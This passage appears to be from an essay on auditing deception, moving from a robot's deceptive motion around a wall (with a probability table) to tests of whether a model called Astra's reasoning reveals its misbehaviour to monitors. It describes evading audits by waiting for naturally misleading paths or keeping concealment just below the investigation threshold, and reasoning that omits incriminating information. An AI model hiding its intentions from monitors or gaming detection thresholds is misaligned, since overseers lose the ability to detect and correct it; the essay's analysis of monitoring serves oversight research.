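The efficient path has to be efficient in the robot's actual surroundings. Suppose a long wall runs to the right from the point (−1, 2), so the shortest route to B goes around its left end. The table gives the probability of B when the robot is level with the wall, for an observer who doesn't know about the wall and for one who takes it into account.

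| Route to B | Length | Probability of B, ignoring the wall | Probability of B, allowing for the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route, past the end of the wall at (−1, 2) | 6.71 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Wider swing, through (−2.5, 2) | 9.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

An auditor who ignored the wall would compare the 0.16 probability of B with the 0.92 for a straight line to B, a method that would also accuse an honest robot of a feint. The shortest route around the wall would have left the observer undecided, and the wider swing lowered the probability of B by another 0.41 at that point. The wall does not explain the swing, which made the route 35 per cent longer.

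The audit measures a motion's effect, not its purpose, so a high score is a reason to investigate rather than proof of deception. A faulty motor could push the arm to one side and produce the same score. A low score does not prove honesty, because the efficient path is sometimes misleading itself, as many of the shortest routes on Masters and Sardiña's maps were. A robot would pass the audit if it waited for such an opportunity, or if its planner kept its excess concealment just below the level that triggers an investigation.

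Tests of monitorability are similar. The testers know what the model did wrong and check whether someone reading its reasoning would have found out. According to the system card passage in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the tests measure how much incriminating information about the misbehaviour the reasoning contains.

These tests have no baseline like a robot's shortest route, which can be worked out from a map, because there is no agreed standard for how much an honest model would write about a given task. A short explanation may leave something out because the model is hiding it or because the task was easy. OpenAI instead compares Astra with earlier models, which can show that monitorability is falling but not how much of an agent's intention a reader is missing.

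An audit also needs a known case to work on. Because somebody had noticed the failures of its long-running model, OpenAI was able to use what it learned from them to build new evaluations and to monitor whole runs instead of single actions. It then restored limited access.
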